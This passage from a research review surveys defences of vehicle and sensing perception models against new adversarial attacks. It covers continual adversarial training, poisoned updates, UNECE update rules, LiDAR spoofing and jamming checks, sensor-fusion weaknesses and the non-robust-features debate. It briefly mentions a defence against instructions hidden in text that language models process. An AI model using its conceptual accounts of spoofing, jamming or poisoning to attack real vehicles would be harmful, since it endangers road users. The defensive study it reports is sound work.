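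But all nine attacks in the ImageNet test search the $\ell_\infty$ set, so they count as one attack type under the definitions used earlier. Wang and colleagues ran a harder sequence on CIFAR-10 that also included $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks and attacks that change only a few pixels. Average accuracy over the attacks introduced so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% by the ninth attack. A version with plentiful examples and a separate model for each attack stayed near 95%, which suggests that the shortage of examples and memory caused most of the decline. Neither test included warps or colour shifts.

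CAD's accuracy on unseen attacks also rose with each update at first. Wang and colleagues tested this over a long sequence of simulated attacks. Average accuracy on four unseen attacks rose from 71.9% at the start to 86.1% after 20 updates and 88.7% after 30, with no further gain after ten more. They conclude that a model adapted to a diverse enough set of attacks might resist new ones without further updates.

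This conclusion goes well beyond the test. The four unseen attacks closely resemble the one used in the initial training, so the plateau shows only that CAD had learned about as much as it could about that family of attacks. Wang and colleagues say that too few real attack types exist to find the saturation point by experiment. If simulated attacks are sufficient, a developer could run all 30 before deployment, which would make this a way to train for unforeseen attacks rather than a reason to keep updating the defence.

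CAD's most important limitation is its assumption that attackers know the original model's design and training data but don't know that the defence exists. The reported figures therefore measure how well CAD handles perturbations built against the original model. An adaptive attacker would target all three networks together, and could try to make the third network treat a perturbed image as clean and rely on the original model, whose accuracy under these attacks was close to zero. CAD might still resist such an attacker to some extent, but the tests provide no evidence that it would.

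*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) supports this concern with a different kind of classifier, a network that learns from a stream of data by adding categories as it goes. In some tests, training on perturbations prepared in advance gave the best accuracy under transferred attacks but poor accuracy against attackers with full access to the network. The network had apparently learned to recognise those particular perturbations without becoming harder to fool.

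### Separate parts for separate attacks

Some newer methods try to avoid forgetting by keeping what the model learns about each attack partly separate. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) freezes a large pretrained vision model and adds several small sets of trainable weights, called experts, which all attacks share. Each new attack gets its own router, a single layer that determines how to combine the experts. Because a deployed system doesn't know which attack it faces, another network selects the router for each image. To train that network, the method stores the mean and spread of the features for each past attack instead of the images.

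After a sequence of seven attacks on the full ImageNet, this method, DDeR, was 60.7% to 64.1% accurate on each attack and 75.9% accurate on clean images. The best earlier continual method in the comparison scored 54.8% to 57.7% on the attacks and 71.5% on clean images. Some of the seven attacks again search the same perturbation set, although one changes only a few pixels. DDeR also has to choose a router, and an attacker can try to corrupt that choice. If a perturbation leads to the wrong router, the image could be processed by experts combined for a different attack.

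In related work outside sensing, *COPA* (2026) presents a defence for language models against malicious instructions hidden in the text they process. The defence updates the model on new attacks and replays older ones, also to limit forgetting.

### How long a system stays exposed

Suppose a new attack type appears every 180 days and the defender takes 30 days to recover from each one. The system is then exposed for

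$$\frac{30}{180} = \frac{1}{6}$$

of the time, or about 61 days a year. An attack every 180 days is not an extreme assumption. The four sensor attacks listed in the first section appeared over two years, although few vehicles carry every sensor they affect.

If attacks arrive at random instead of at regular intervals, some exposed periods overlap, and the share of time exposed falls slightly, to 15%. A vehicle with four sensors, each subject to a new attack every 180 days on average, would have at least one sensor exposed 49% of the time. If recovery takes longer than the interval between attacks, the system is always exposed to at least one attack. The first software-only defence against phantom points from mirrors appeared 14 months after the attack, and only as a research paper.

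Faster training substantially reduces exposure only if training takes up much of the recovery time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the last update took 3.35 hours, compared with 61.09 hours for training from scratch. Saving 58 hours would shorten a 30-day recovery to 27.6 days and cut exposure from 16.7% to 15.3%. But retraining a large perception model takes far longer. If it took 20 of the 30 days and fine-tuning were 18 times faster, as on CIFAR-10, recovery would take about 11 days and exposure fall to 6%.

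The calculation treats a model as either fully exposed or fully protected, but a model may partly resist a new attack before any update. In the CIFAR-10 sequence, a model not yet trained on StAdv was 48.2% accurate under that attack with the penalty and 2.1% accurate without the penalty. An attacker who knows about the exposed month will act during it, so this difference probably matters more than a few points of accuracy after recovery. Updating therefore complements robust initial training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, recommends testing defences on a continuous stream of attacks and measuring the cumulative harm, which would account for both the length of each exposed period and the damage done during it.

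### Who notices the attack, and who labels it

Recovery can't start until the defender knows about the attack. If an attack goes unnoticed for 90 days and recovery then takes 30, the system in the example above is exposed two thirds of the time. Dai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that when an attacker finds a new attack type first, the defender needs a monitoring system that can detect the attack and reproduce it for training.

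Monitoring has the problems already described for detectors, including frequent false alarms. It also has to distinguish attacks from ordinary change, such as a Wi-Fi sensor's move to a new room, or the defence will update incorrectly. *OpenEvoShield* (2026), which protects groups of cooperating AI agents, estimates changes in normal behaviour and changes in attacks separately and adapts to them at different speeds. In a case where normal behaviour changed just as an attack began, its false-alarm rate stayed below 4.2%, compared with 18.3% for a method that treated all changes alike. A similar approach might work for sensors, but normal radio conditions are probably harder to model than the normal behaviour of agents.

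Once a detector flags suspicious inputs, the defender needs correct labels for them. Dai and colleagues (2024) suggest that people could label a small number of flagged inputs, or that a generative model could estimate what the clean input looked like. An attacker could target the detector or the generative model too. Labelling is harder for some sensors than for others. A person can usually see the pedestrian in a slightly perturbed photograph, but nobody can tell from raw Wi-Fi data whether someone was walking or falling. To label Wi-Fi data, the defender would need a second record of the same moment, such as a video.

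Even a complete description of an attack may not be enough to train a defence against it. Anyone with the StAdv code can apply that attack to millions of stored images. The pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras, however, corrupts separate exposures before the camera merges them, and finished images do not contain those exposures. The defender would have to simulate them or record new ones. If the attack makes a frame almost completely dark, fine-tuning cannot recover a pedestrian who is no longer visible in it.

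An attacker can also exploit the update itself. CAD learns from as few as 100 images, so an attacker who contributes ten mislabelled ones can control a tenth of the training data. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, ran more than 4,480 simulations of poisoned updates on small image data sets. They found that tampered data in one update could stop a model from learning properly in the next, and could also make it forget what it had learned before. Such tampering is hard to detect because the poisoned update may look normal and the damage appears only later. Defences often assume that it won't happen. *COPA*, for example, assumes that the attacker can't alter the training data or the stored examples.

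A carmaker can reduce the risk of poisoning by training only on perturbations that its own engineers generate from trusted data. That takes longer than learning directly from what the cars record, so the cars stay exposed to new attacks for longer.

### The rules for updating vehicles

Carmakers can't simply send a retrained model to every car as soon as it is ready. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets requirements for type approval, the permission a manufacturer needs before it can sell a vehicle type. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cyber security, and its *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. According to the trade publication SecureWorld, the update rules applied to new vehicle types in the EU from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024.

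Regulation 155 requires much of what supporters of updating want. The manufacturer must continually monitor vehicles on the road and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. It must also report to the authority at least once a year, including on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors and attacks on the update process, such as forging an update or blocking a genuine one, which can leave vehicles exposed indefinitely.

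Manufacturers must deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with threats that need a response, but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days, so a manufacturer could argue that 30 days is reasonable, or 300. The duties also continue after production ends, until no vehicle of the type remains in use, and it may be unclear who enforces them during that period. A document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, contains a request for guidance on the legal basis for these later duties and on which authority they concern.

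Suppliers add another step to updating a defence. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and that they must show how they manage risks from their suppliers. If a LiDAR company's detection model is vulnerable, the company may have to produce the fix, but the carmaker remains responsible for the approved vehicle.

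Regulation 156 affects how quickly a manufacturer can deploy the fix. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it has passed verification and validation. The manufacturer must also assess whether earlier test results still cover the modified vehicle. A retrained perception model could change when the car brakes, so old braking tests might no longer apply. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle's cyber security performance, and the authority can ask for further tests. This process is designed for distinct, documented updates, so it would be hard to apply to a defence that learned continuously from incoming data or a car that retrained its own models overnight.

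These checks lengthen the recovery time, but forgetting is a good reason to have them. In the CIFAR-10 sequence, the model fine-tuned only on the newest attack at each step, without the penalty, ended with 90.4% accuracy on clean images and 69.0% under ReColor, the latest attack. Its accuracy under StAdv, which it had learned to resist two updates earlier, had fallen to 3.9%. A manufacturer that tested the model only on clean images and ReColor would have missed this and approved it.

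## The view that physical laws and other sensors can expose an attack

A consistency check tests whether a sensor reading agrees with physics, earlier readings or other sensors. Supporters hope such checks can expose an attack the first time it happens, whereas a defender can update a model only after recognising the attack and obtaining examples of it. They argue that an attacker who can choose any perturbation still can't change how real objects behave. A real pedestrian blocks the laser pulses that would otherwise reach the wall behind her, moves along a continuous path, and reflects radio waves as well as light. A fake pedestrian would have to reproduce all of these effects at once, but most attacks reproduce only the features that the target model uses.

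LiDAR spoofing is a good test of this idea because attackers and defenders have been responding to each other's work for years. The attacker uses a laser to add false returns to the point cloud.

### How 60 points could pass for a car

An attack from 2019 needed only 60 false points to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect a car just ahead, whereas a real car at that distance produces about 2,000. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) investigates why so few points were enough.

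Real cars also produce few points when they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle, and detection models learn to recognise cars from those few points. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and moved each set to 5 to 8 metres in front of the LiDAR, with nothing in between. All three models they tested still detected every car, and 99.5% of the confidence scores changed by less than 10%. Moving 100 distant cars closer gave much the same result.

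These scenes are physically impossible, because most of a car's near side can't be missing if nothing stands in front of it, and a solid car door can't let most laser pulses through. The models had learned neither rule. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the models mainly combine information from neighbouring points, while the object that hides a car may be several metres away.

An attacker who knew nothing about the model could imitate the points of a partly hidden car. With more than 60 false points, this worked over 80% of the time against all three models. Training on examples of the attack lowered its success rate only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one model and from 88.3% to 79.7% on another, and it made both models much worse at detecting real cars that were hard to see.

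### CARLO and SVF

CARLO, the first of two defences by Sun and colleagues, checks each detected car by working out where the laser pulses went. If an attacker fakes 60 returns from a car that should have produced 2,000, most of the other pulses pass straight through the supposed car and hit the road or buildings behind it. CARLO looks for this in two stages:

1. A fast test takes all the points in the direction of the detected box and calculates what share of them lie behind it. A very high or very low share settles the matter in about 5 milliseconds.
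2. For unclear cases, a slower test divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and counts those that a pulse crossed on its way to something else. Air must fill these cubes, so the share

$$f = \frac{\text{cubes known to be empty}}{\text{all cubes in the box}}$$

should be low for a real car and high for a fake one.

A box the size of a car contains about 600 cubes. If pulses crossed 480 of them, the fraction crossed, $f$, would be 0.8. On KITTI, the values of $f$ for real and fake cars did not overlap. The slower test takes about 100 milliseconds per car, but few cars need it, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

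CARLO reduced the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 9.5% when the attack used 200 false points, the most that the researchers' equipment could reliably produce. With CARLO, the average success rate over all attack strengths was 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were fake, and the real cars it flagged were at least 40 metres away. CARLO also removed some ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed that a model had detected as a car.

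The second defence, SVF (sequential view fusion), teaches the model about occlusion. It first projects the points onto a flat image as seen from the LiDAR, where a hidden car and the car hiding it appear next to each other. One network estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the usual 3D detector then receives the points with these estimates attached. This reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.3%, although average precision on moderately difficult cars fell by two to three points. Two earlier designs that also combined the flat image with a 3D view remained as vulnerable as before because the 3D features dominated their output.

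Sun and colleagues also tested CARLO against an adaptive attacker who tried to shrink the detected box so that it would contain less empty space. The attack failed, but the attacker could only move and rotate the false points as a rigid group, which hardly changes the size of the box. A more flexible attacker might do better.

The limit of 200 points on an attack matters more. Sun and colleagues concede that with around 1,500 well-placed points, a fake car would look real to any check of this kind, and that the vehicle should then brake. Attack equipment has since passed the 200-point limit. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attackers replaced nearly all the points across 80° of a LiDAR's view. For a LiDAR with 32 lasers that takes a measurement every 0.2°, that span contains 12,800 points. With so many points, a fake car could be dense enough to satisfy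 the rules of occlusion.

### Checking where an object came from

A fake car with a complete surface still has to appear from somewhere. 3D-TC2, which You, Hau and Demetriou (2021) presented in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, checks whether earlier scans give any reason to expect it:

1. A motion-prediction network takes the previous 20 scans and predicts what will occupy each cell of a map of the surroundings, such as a vehicle, a pedestrian or background.
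2. An ordinary detector finds objects in the current scan and draws a box around each.
3. The defence lays the boxes over the map. If the most common prediction inside a "car" box is "background", it flags the car as a possible fake.

The researchers inserted a fake object about 8 metres ahead in each of 362 scans. Among the fakes that deceived the detector, 3D-TC2 caught over 98% of the cars but only 47% to 57% of the pedestrians, depending on the detector. It caught 95% of the cyclists with one detector and 46% with the other. Even the 95% is not reassuring, because the same rule would probably flag most real cyclists as fakes. Inside the boxes around real cyclists nearby, the network had predicted "bike" for only 1% to 3% of the cells.

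Each fake appeared in only one scan. If an attacker keeps one in place for about a second, all 20 earlier scans will contain it, and the network may start to predict it. The defence would then depend on having caught the fake when it first appeared. An attacker could also introduce a fake far away and gradually bring it closer. 3D-TC2 would miss a real object that the attacker had hidden from the start, since the object would be absent from the earlier scans too.

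The assumption that real objects never appear suddenly fails when a child runs out from behind a parked van. She moves continuously, but she first appears in the LiDAR data when she is already close. A check that removed her as a fake would suppress an urgent warning. You et al. recommend that a car prioritize avoiding a collision in cases where the check is wrong. But the car can't tell which cases those are, and if it brakes for every flagged object, an attacker can still force an emergency stop with a fake one.

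### Following individual points

The checks above depend on the detector's boxes, which may fit small objects badly. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) works with the points directly. It estimates how each point moves from one scan to the next, shifts the points of the last ten scans to where they should be now, and adds the new scan. It then groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an older point. Any remaining cluster contains only points from the new scan and may be fake.

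A fake object can distort the estimate of motion, because the method may match real older points to the false new ones. To prevent this, the researchers penalise differences in movement between points in the same cluster:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} \|v_i - v_j\|^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the estimated movement of point $i$ and $N$ is the number of clustered points. If one side of a parked car seems to move 3 metres towards a fake while the other side stays still, the penalty is large, so the method looks for a better explanation.

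Cho and colleagues compared the three defences on nuScenes, another public collection of driving data. These are the results in per cent for fakes of up to 200 points:

| Defence | False alarms | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| 3D-TC2, first detector | 20.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| 3D-TC2, second detector | 19.6 | 98.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
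| ADoPT | 4.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 |

CARLO flagged attacked and normal scans almost equally often, so it was practically useless here. Even against the sparse fake cars it was designed for, it caught 54.4%, with 47.9% false alarms. Part of the difference from the earlier results comes from counting whole scans, since a scan with many cars gives many chances for a false alarm. The sensor probably matters too, because KITTI was recorded with a 64-laser LiDAR and nuScenes with a 32-laser one, which leaves larger gaps between points. Occlusion works the same way for both sensors, but CARLO's thresholds came from KITTI and may not suit nuScenes.

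ADoPT has a similar weakness because it uses one definition of a cluster for dense fakes (at least 17 points, close together) and another for sparse ones (at least 9, further apart). A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to choose one definition or run both, and running both would add false alarms.

At ten scans a second, ADoPT's false-alarm rate of 4.5% would also produce 1,620 false alarms an hour. Each check takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres, well past a fake object that appeared 8 metres ahead. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the accuracy.

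The tests of ADoPT and 3D-TC2 used fake objects that appeared in a single scan. Cho and colleagues leave attacks that remove objects to future work. ADoPT also misses fakes that touch real objects, because the two form one cluster. Cho and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. It would matter more if the fake made a parked car seem to stick out into the lane.

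### Random pulses, jamming and reconstruction

LiDAR manufacturers can make their sensors harder to spoof. To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to send a pulse at the right moment after the LiDAR fires. Some newer LiDARs randomly vary the timing of their pulses, so the false points scatter. Others give each pulse a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint, and reject returns without it. Both features were first meant to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another. Neither would stop an attack that uses a mirror, because the mirror returns the LiDAR's own pulses.

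Attackers responded with jamming, which gives up control over where the false points appear. The attacker's laser fires so fast that false pulses reach the LiDAR during nearly every measurement, without needing to be synchronised with it. These pulses are usually stronger than the genuine echo, and they turn the point cloud into random noise. This can hide a real car, but the attacker can no longer make a fake one appear. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier tests, neither random timing nor fingerprints prevented serious failures such as missed pedestrians.

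The checks on objects don't work here because the jammed scan no longer contains recognisable objects. In April 2026, Yoshida and colleagues presented PULSAR-Net, which works on an earlier stage of the signal. For each measurement, a LiDAR records how the strength of the returning light changes over time, but it normally keeps only the time of one peak. The full recording often still contains the genuine echo as a smaller peak.

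PULSAR-Net finds the real LiDAR echo among an attacker's false pulses, relying partly on a physical difference between the two. Many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once in different directions. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same moments. Real echoes arrive at different times because the lasers hit objects at different distances. A neural network uses these patterns to mark the false pulses. The software then removes them and takes the strongest remaining peak as the real echo.

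In simulated jamming of nuScenes scans, PULSAR-Net placed 86.1% of points within half a metre of their true distance when the LiDAR fired five lasers at once, and 68.0% when it fired one at a time. Without any defence, the figure was 3.4%. Subtracting the average signal of the five receivers gave only 38.3%, because this left some false pulses and weakened the real echoes.

The researchers then tested the network, which had trained only on simulations, on a real LiDAR under a real jamming attack. It recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to about 30 km/h. This is strong evidence that a jammed scan still contains useful information. However, the researchers had to develop a special LiDAR with a supplier because ordinary ones don't output the full recording. Missing more than a quarter of the hidden vehicles would also be dangerous on a real road.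 A stronger laser might overload the receivers and leave no echo to recover.

### Moving walls and the inertial check

Spoofing can also make a vehicle misjudge its own position. Many robots and driverless cars estimate their movement by aligning each LiDAR scan with earlier ones while building a map, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Earlier spoofing attacks on SLAM added a stationary fake wall. These attacks worked mainly in open places, because the many real surfaces in a city street outweighed the fake wall.

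In March 2026, Nagata and colleagues showed that a fake wall does much more damage if it moves. Their D-SLAMSpoof attack changes the wall's distance from scan to scan as much as possible without the SLAM software rejecting the points as errors. The software then treats part of the wall's movement as the vehicle's own. In simulations at 100 locations on each of three courses, the share of attacks that caused a position error of at least 3 metres rose from 22.8% with a stationary wall to 87.2% with a moving one. In an indoor test on a real LiDAR, the attack succeeded nearly every time against all three SLAM programs tested. According to earlier work cited in the paper, an error of 0.29 metres can be enough for a car to leave its lane on an ordinary road.

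For most of the attack, the wall moves smoothly at a speed that would be normal for a vehicle, so a check for objects that appear suddenly might flag its arrival but not its later movement. ISD-SLAM, the defence in the same paper, uses a different physical constraint. Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation directly, and a laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't affect them. ISD-SLAM compares the movement estimated by SLAM with the movement estimated from these sensors:

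$$D = w_1 E_{\text{direction}} + w_2 E_{\text{speed}}.$$

The two errors measure how much the estimates differ in direction and speed, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each error counts. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores SLAM and navigates by its inertial sensors. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

In simulation, the check detected 97% of the spoofing errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It also prevented the sudden jumps in position. Unlike PULSAR-Net, it needs only sensors that most such vehicles already have. But Nagata and colleagues tested the attack on real hardware and not the defence, and they note that good weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

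A patient attacker might also stay below the detection threshold. A false sideways speed of 0.1 metres a second would shift the estimated position by 0.3 metres in three seconds, and a disagreement that small could easily be ordinary sensor error. Nagata and colleagues did not test an attack designed to stay below the threshold. Inertial estimates also drift, so a vehicle can't rely on them for long. This matters less against the attacker in the study, who has only one roadside device, which the vehicle soon passes.

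The moving wall attack also requires the attacker to know when the LiDAR will fire. Nagata and colleagues expect random pulse timing to limit it, so the attack mainly threatens older LiDARs. Jamming can still disrupt newer ones.

### When a second sensor helps

Inertial sensors are useful in ISD-SLAM because the attacker's laser can't reach them. The same reasoning supports comparing a LiDAR with a camera or radar, but how much this helps depends on what the car does when the sensors' readings conflict.

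Suppose a car has two sensors, and an attacker can fool each one 10% of the time, independently. If the car accepts an object only when both sensors detect it, the attacker has to fool both to create a phantom object, which works 1% of the time. But the attacker can hide a real object by fooling either one, which works 19% of the time. If the car instead accepts an object that either sensor detects, the two success rates swap. A second sensor protects against one kind of attack but makes the other easier. With three sensors and a majority vote, both kinds succeed 2.8% of the time, in line with the rule that a system can tolerate attacks on fewer than half of its sensors.

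These figures depend on the sensors being independent, which can fail in several ways. The light-bending film from August 2026 can shift the view of both a LiDAR and a camera. A single camera also measures distance only indirectly, so it is a poor check on a LiDAR's distances. A 2022 attack exploited this by placing false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. The camera showed a car in that direction, so the two sensors seemed to agree.

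Consistency checks are also unsuitable when the sensors record an object accurately but the model misclassifies it. A stop sign with a misleading sticker still blocks light, stays in place and appears to every sensor, so its physical behaviour does not reveal the model's error.

### Cameras and radar under attack

Instead of comparing detections, many fusion systems use one network that learns how much weight to give each sensor, and this can remove much of the protection. In October 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such systems on nuScenes, disturbing either the camera or the radar but never both. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, and the other three estimate distances. The table compares the mildest vertical blur in the tests with the removal of 70% of the radar points:

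| System | Measure | Mild camera blur | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −20% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection score | −14% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +48% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +3% |
| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +2% |

The 20% and 251% figures that Zhou and colleagues highlight come from the worst-affected system for each task, but camera blur also did far more damage to the other systems than the loss of most radar points. In several tests, moderate blur did nearly as much harm as the strongest blur, which affected three times as many pixels.

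These systems withstand radar attacks largely because they rely mainly on the camera. The detectors usually find possible objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match them. False radar points therefore do little harm, but when the camera misses a car, the system may also discard the radar points that could have revealed it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since nobody can say how much blur equals losing 70% of the radar points. The researchers also didn't design the disturbances to exploit a particular system. False radar points that matched objects in the image might do much more damage.

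Zhou and colleagues propose that fusion systems continually estimate how reliable each sensor is. One possible measure compares the distances from the camera and the radar, $d_c$ and $d_r$, with their usual uncertainties, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$:

$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r}.$$

If the camera gives 40 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and the radar gives 25 metres with an uncertainty of 1, then $e$ is 5, which suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show which sensor is at fault. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both readings with a prediction from earlier frames, so that the system can rely less on the sensor that departs from the prediction. They have not built or tested this defence, and an attack that began before those frames could corrupt the prediction too.

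### Deceiving both sensors together

An attacker could evade a check that compares sensors by deceiving them consistently, but few researchers have studied this. Of the 48 attack studies in the April 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues, only seven dealt with sensor fusion, and three of those attacked a single sensor. The survey also found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend adding another, without testing whether that would stop the attack.

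Khan and colleagues simulated the infrared and LiDAR attack mentioned in the first section by pasting a pedestrian into a camera image from KITTI and adding a matching cluster of points at the same position in the LiDAR scan. The model detected the phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene.

Khan and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence that such an attack defeats fusion. They show the result for one scene, and they identify their fusion model as PointPillars, which normally takes only LiDAR points as input. If they used the normal version, the pedestrian in the image had no effect, and the result shows only that false LiDAR points can deceive a LiDAR detector.

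A physical version would also be much harder to carry out. Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows roughly where the camera and LiDAR are relative to each other and can coordinate the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, more than the width of a pedestrian. The infrared light would also have to get through a filter that car cameras use to block it. A second sensor can therefore make an attack much harder, provided that the fusion system uses its measurements.

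## Whether different attacks share something a defence can rely on

A defence against unforeseen attacks needs some property that stays the same when the attack changes. The approaches described so far disagree about what that property is:

- Adversarial training, including Meta Invariance Defense, assumes that some features of the input survive the attack.
- NoiFi assumes that a harmful perturbation lines up with the model's gradients, so that shuffling it makes it harmless.
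- Purification, along with detectors trained on clean data, assumes that perturbed inputs lie some distance from normal data.
- Patch certificates assume that the attack covers a limited area, and secure state estimation assumes that it reaches a limited number of sensors.
- Consistency checks assume that the attacker can't reproduce everything a real object does.

Moving target defences and updates require attacks to have less in common. Moving target defences assume that a perturbation depends on a particular model, and updates assume that an attack will come back after it first appears.

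### Patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument for shared structure. It argues that perturbations work because models rely on real patterns in the data that are too faint or too strange for people to notice.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

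$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture has an average agreement of 0.3 with the label, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5. The attacker can then lower the agreement to −0.2, so that the texture indicates the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. Models learn to use them in ordinary training because they improve accuracy on clean images.

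To test this, they gave each CIFAR-10 image a small perturbation that made a standard model assign it to another class, chosen at random. They then relabelled each image with that class, so that what a person would recognise as a cat might be labelled "ship", and trained a new model on these images. The new model classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so a model relying on the visible features would consistently misclassify ordinary images. The model trained on this version still classified 43.7% correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary images.

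This would explain why perturbations transfer. Two models trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that perturbations transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

However, transfer from one model to another is a different matter from transfer between attack types. The permitted set $\Delta$ is part of the definition, so a feature can be robust to small pixel changes and fragile under a warp. Ilyas and colleagues work out what this means for training in a simple case with normally distributed data. A classifier there gives less weight to directions in which the data vary more. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks makes it treat a direction with variance $s$ as if the variance were

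$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the attack gets stronger. If $\lambda$ is 10, a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137 and a variance of 1 becomes 1.19. The model cuts its reliance on the first direction by a factor of 14 and barely changes its reliance on the second. Training has removed the features that are fragile under the $\ell_2$ norm, and another attack type may exploit the ones that are left.

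### Later tests of the account

According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups set out to challenge the experiments but ended up replicating and extending them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same account to medical scans.

The interpretation has less support. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful to models that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. If so, a sensing system trained differently might share fewer weaknesses with the models attackers practise on.

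Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the relabelling experiments with somewhat lower accuracies (62.0% and 33.4%). They then asked how many perturbations actually use shared features. For each attacked CIFAR-10 model, they trained four more copies from different random starting points and measured how much a successful perturbation changed the copies' combined output. A score of 1 means that the copies see as much difference as between two ordinary images of different classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a quirk of one model, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table gives the percentage of successful perturbations that scored below 0.10:

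| Largest pixel change | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, attacks on an undefended model nearly always use shared features, but more than a third of successful attacks on an adversarially trained model do not. Shared features are therefore less common in attacks on the models a defender would deploy.

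The bugs also respond differently to defences. When Crawford and colleagues built perturbations designed not to transfer, random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label in about 86% of cases, compared with 4.5% for ordinary perturbations. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that still perform well when changed slightly, made bugs rarer but left the shared features as easy to manipulate as before. So even within a single attack type, a defender faces at least two weaknesses that respond to different remedies.

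### Protection across attack types

More direct evidence comes from training against one attack and testing on others. In the first version of ImageNet-UA, by Kang and colleagues, an undefended model scored 14.0 on the six held-out attacks, and moderate $\ell_\infty$ training raised the score to 42.3. Laidlaw and colleagues got a similar benefit from perceptual training. Some robustness therefore carries over between attacks, at least among perturbations of digital images. But stronger $\ell_\infty$ training eventually lowers the held-out score. At the highest strength tested, the score against $\ell_2$ attacks had also fallen, from a peak of 73.6 to 41.9, because the model had come to depend on features that $\ell_\infty$ attacks don't change but other attacks do.

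A detector can also work on attacks and models it wasn't trained on. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* was trained on attacks against one network and was 87% to 95% accurate on three other attacks against a network with a different design.

Two studies outside sensing compare attacks that work in different ways. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a spam filter trained on messages with inserted characters came within 2.3 percentage points of a filter trained on all of the attacks when tested on five similar ones. When the attacker replaced letters with look-alike characters, the gap was 19.8 points. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared a gradient attack with one that uses a tree search. Training against the tree-search attack gave no protection against the gradient attack, and training against the gradient attack did not consistently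 help against the tree-search attack.

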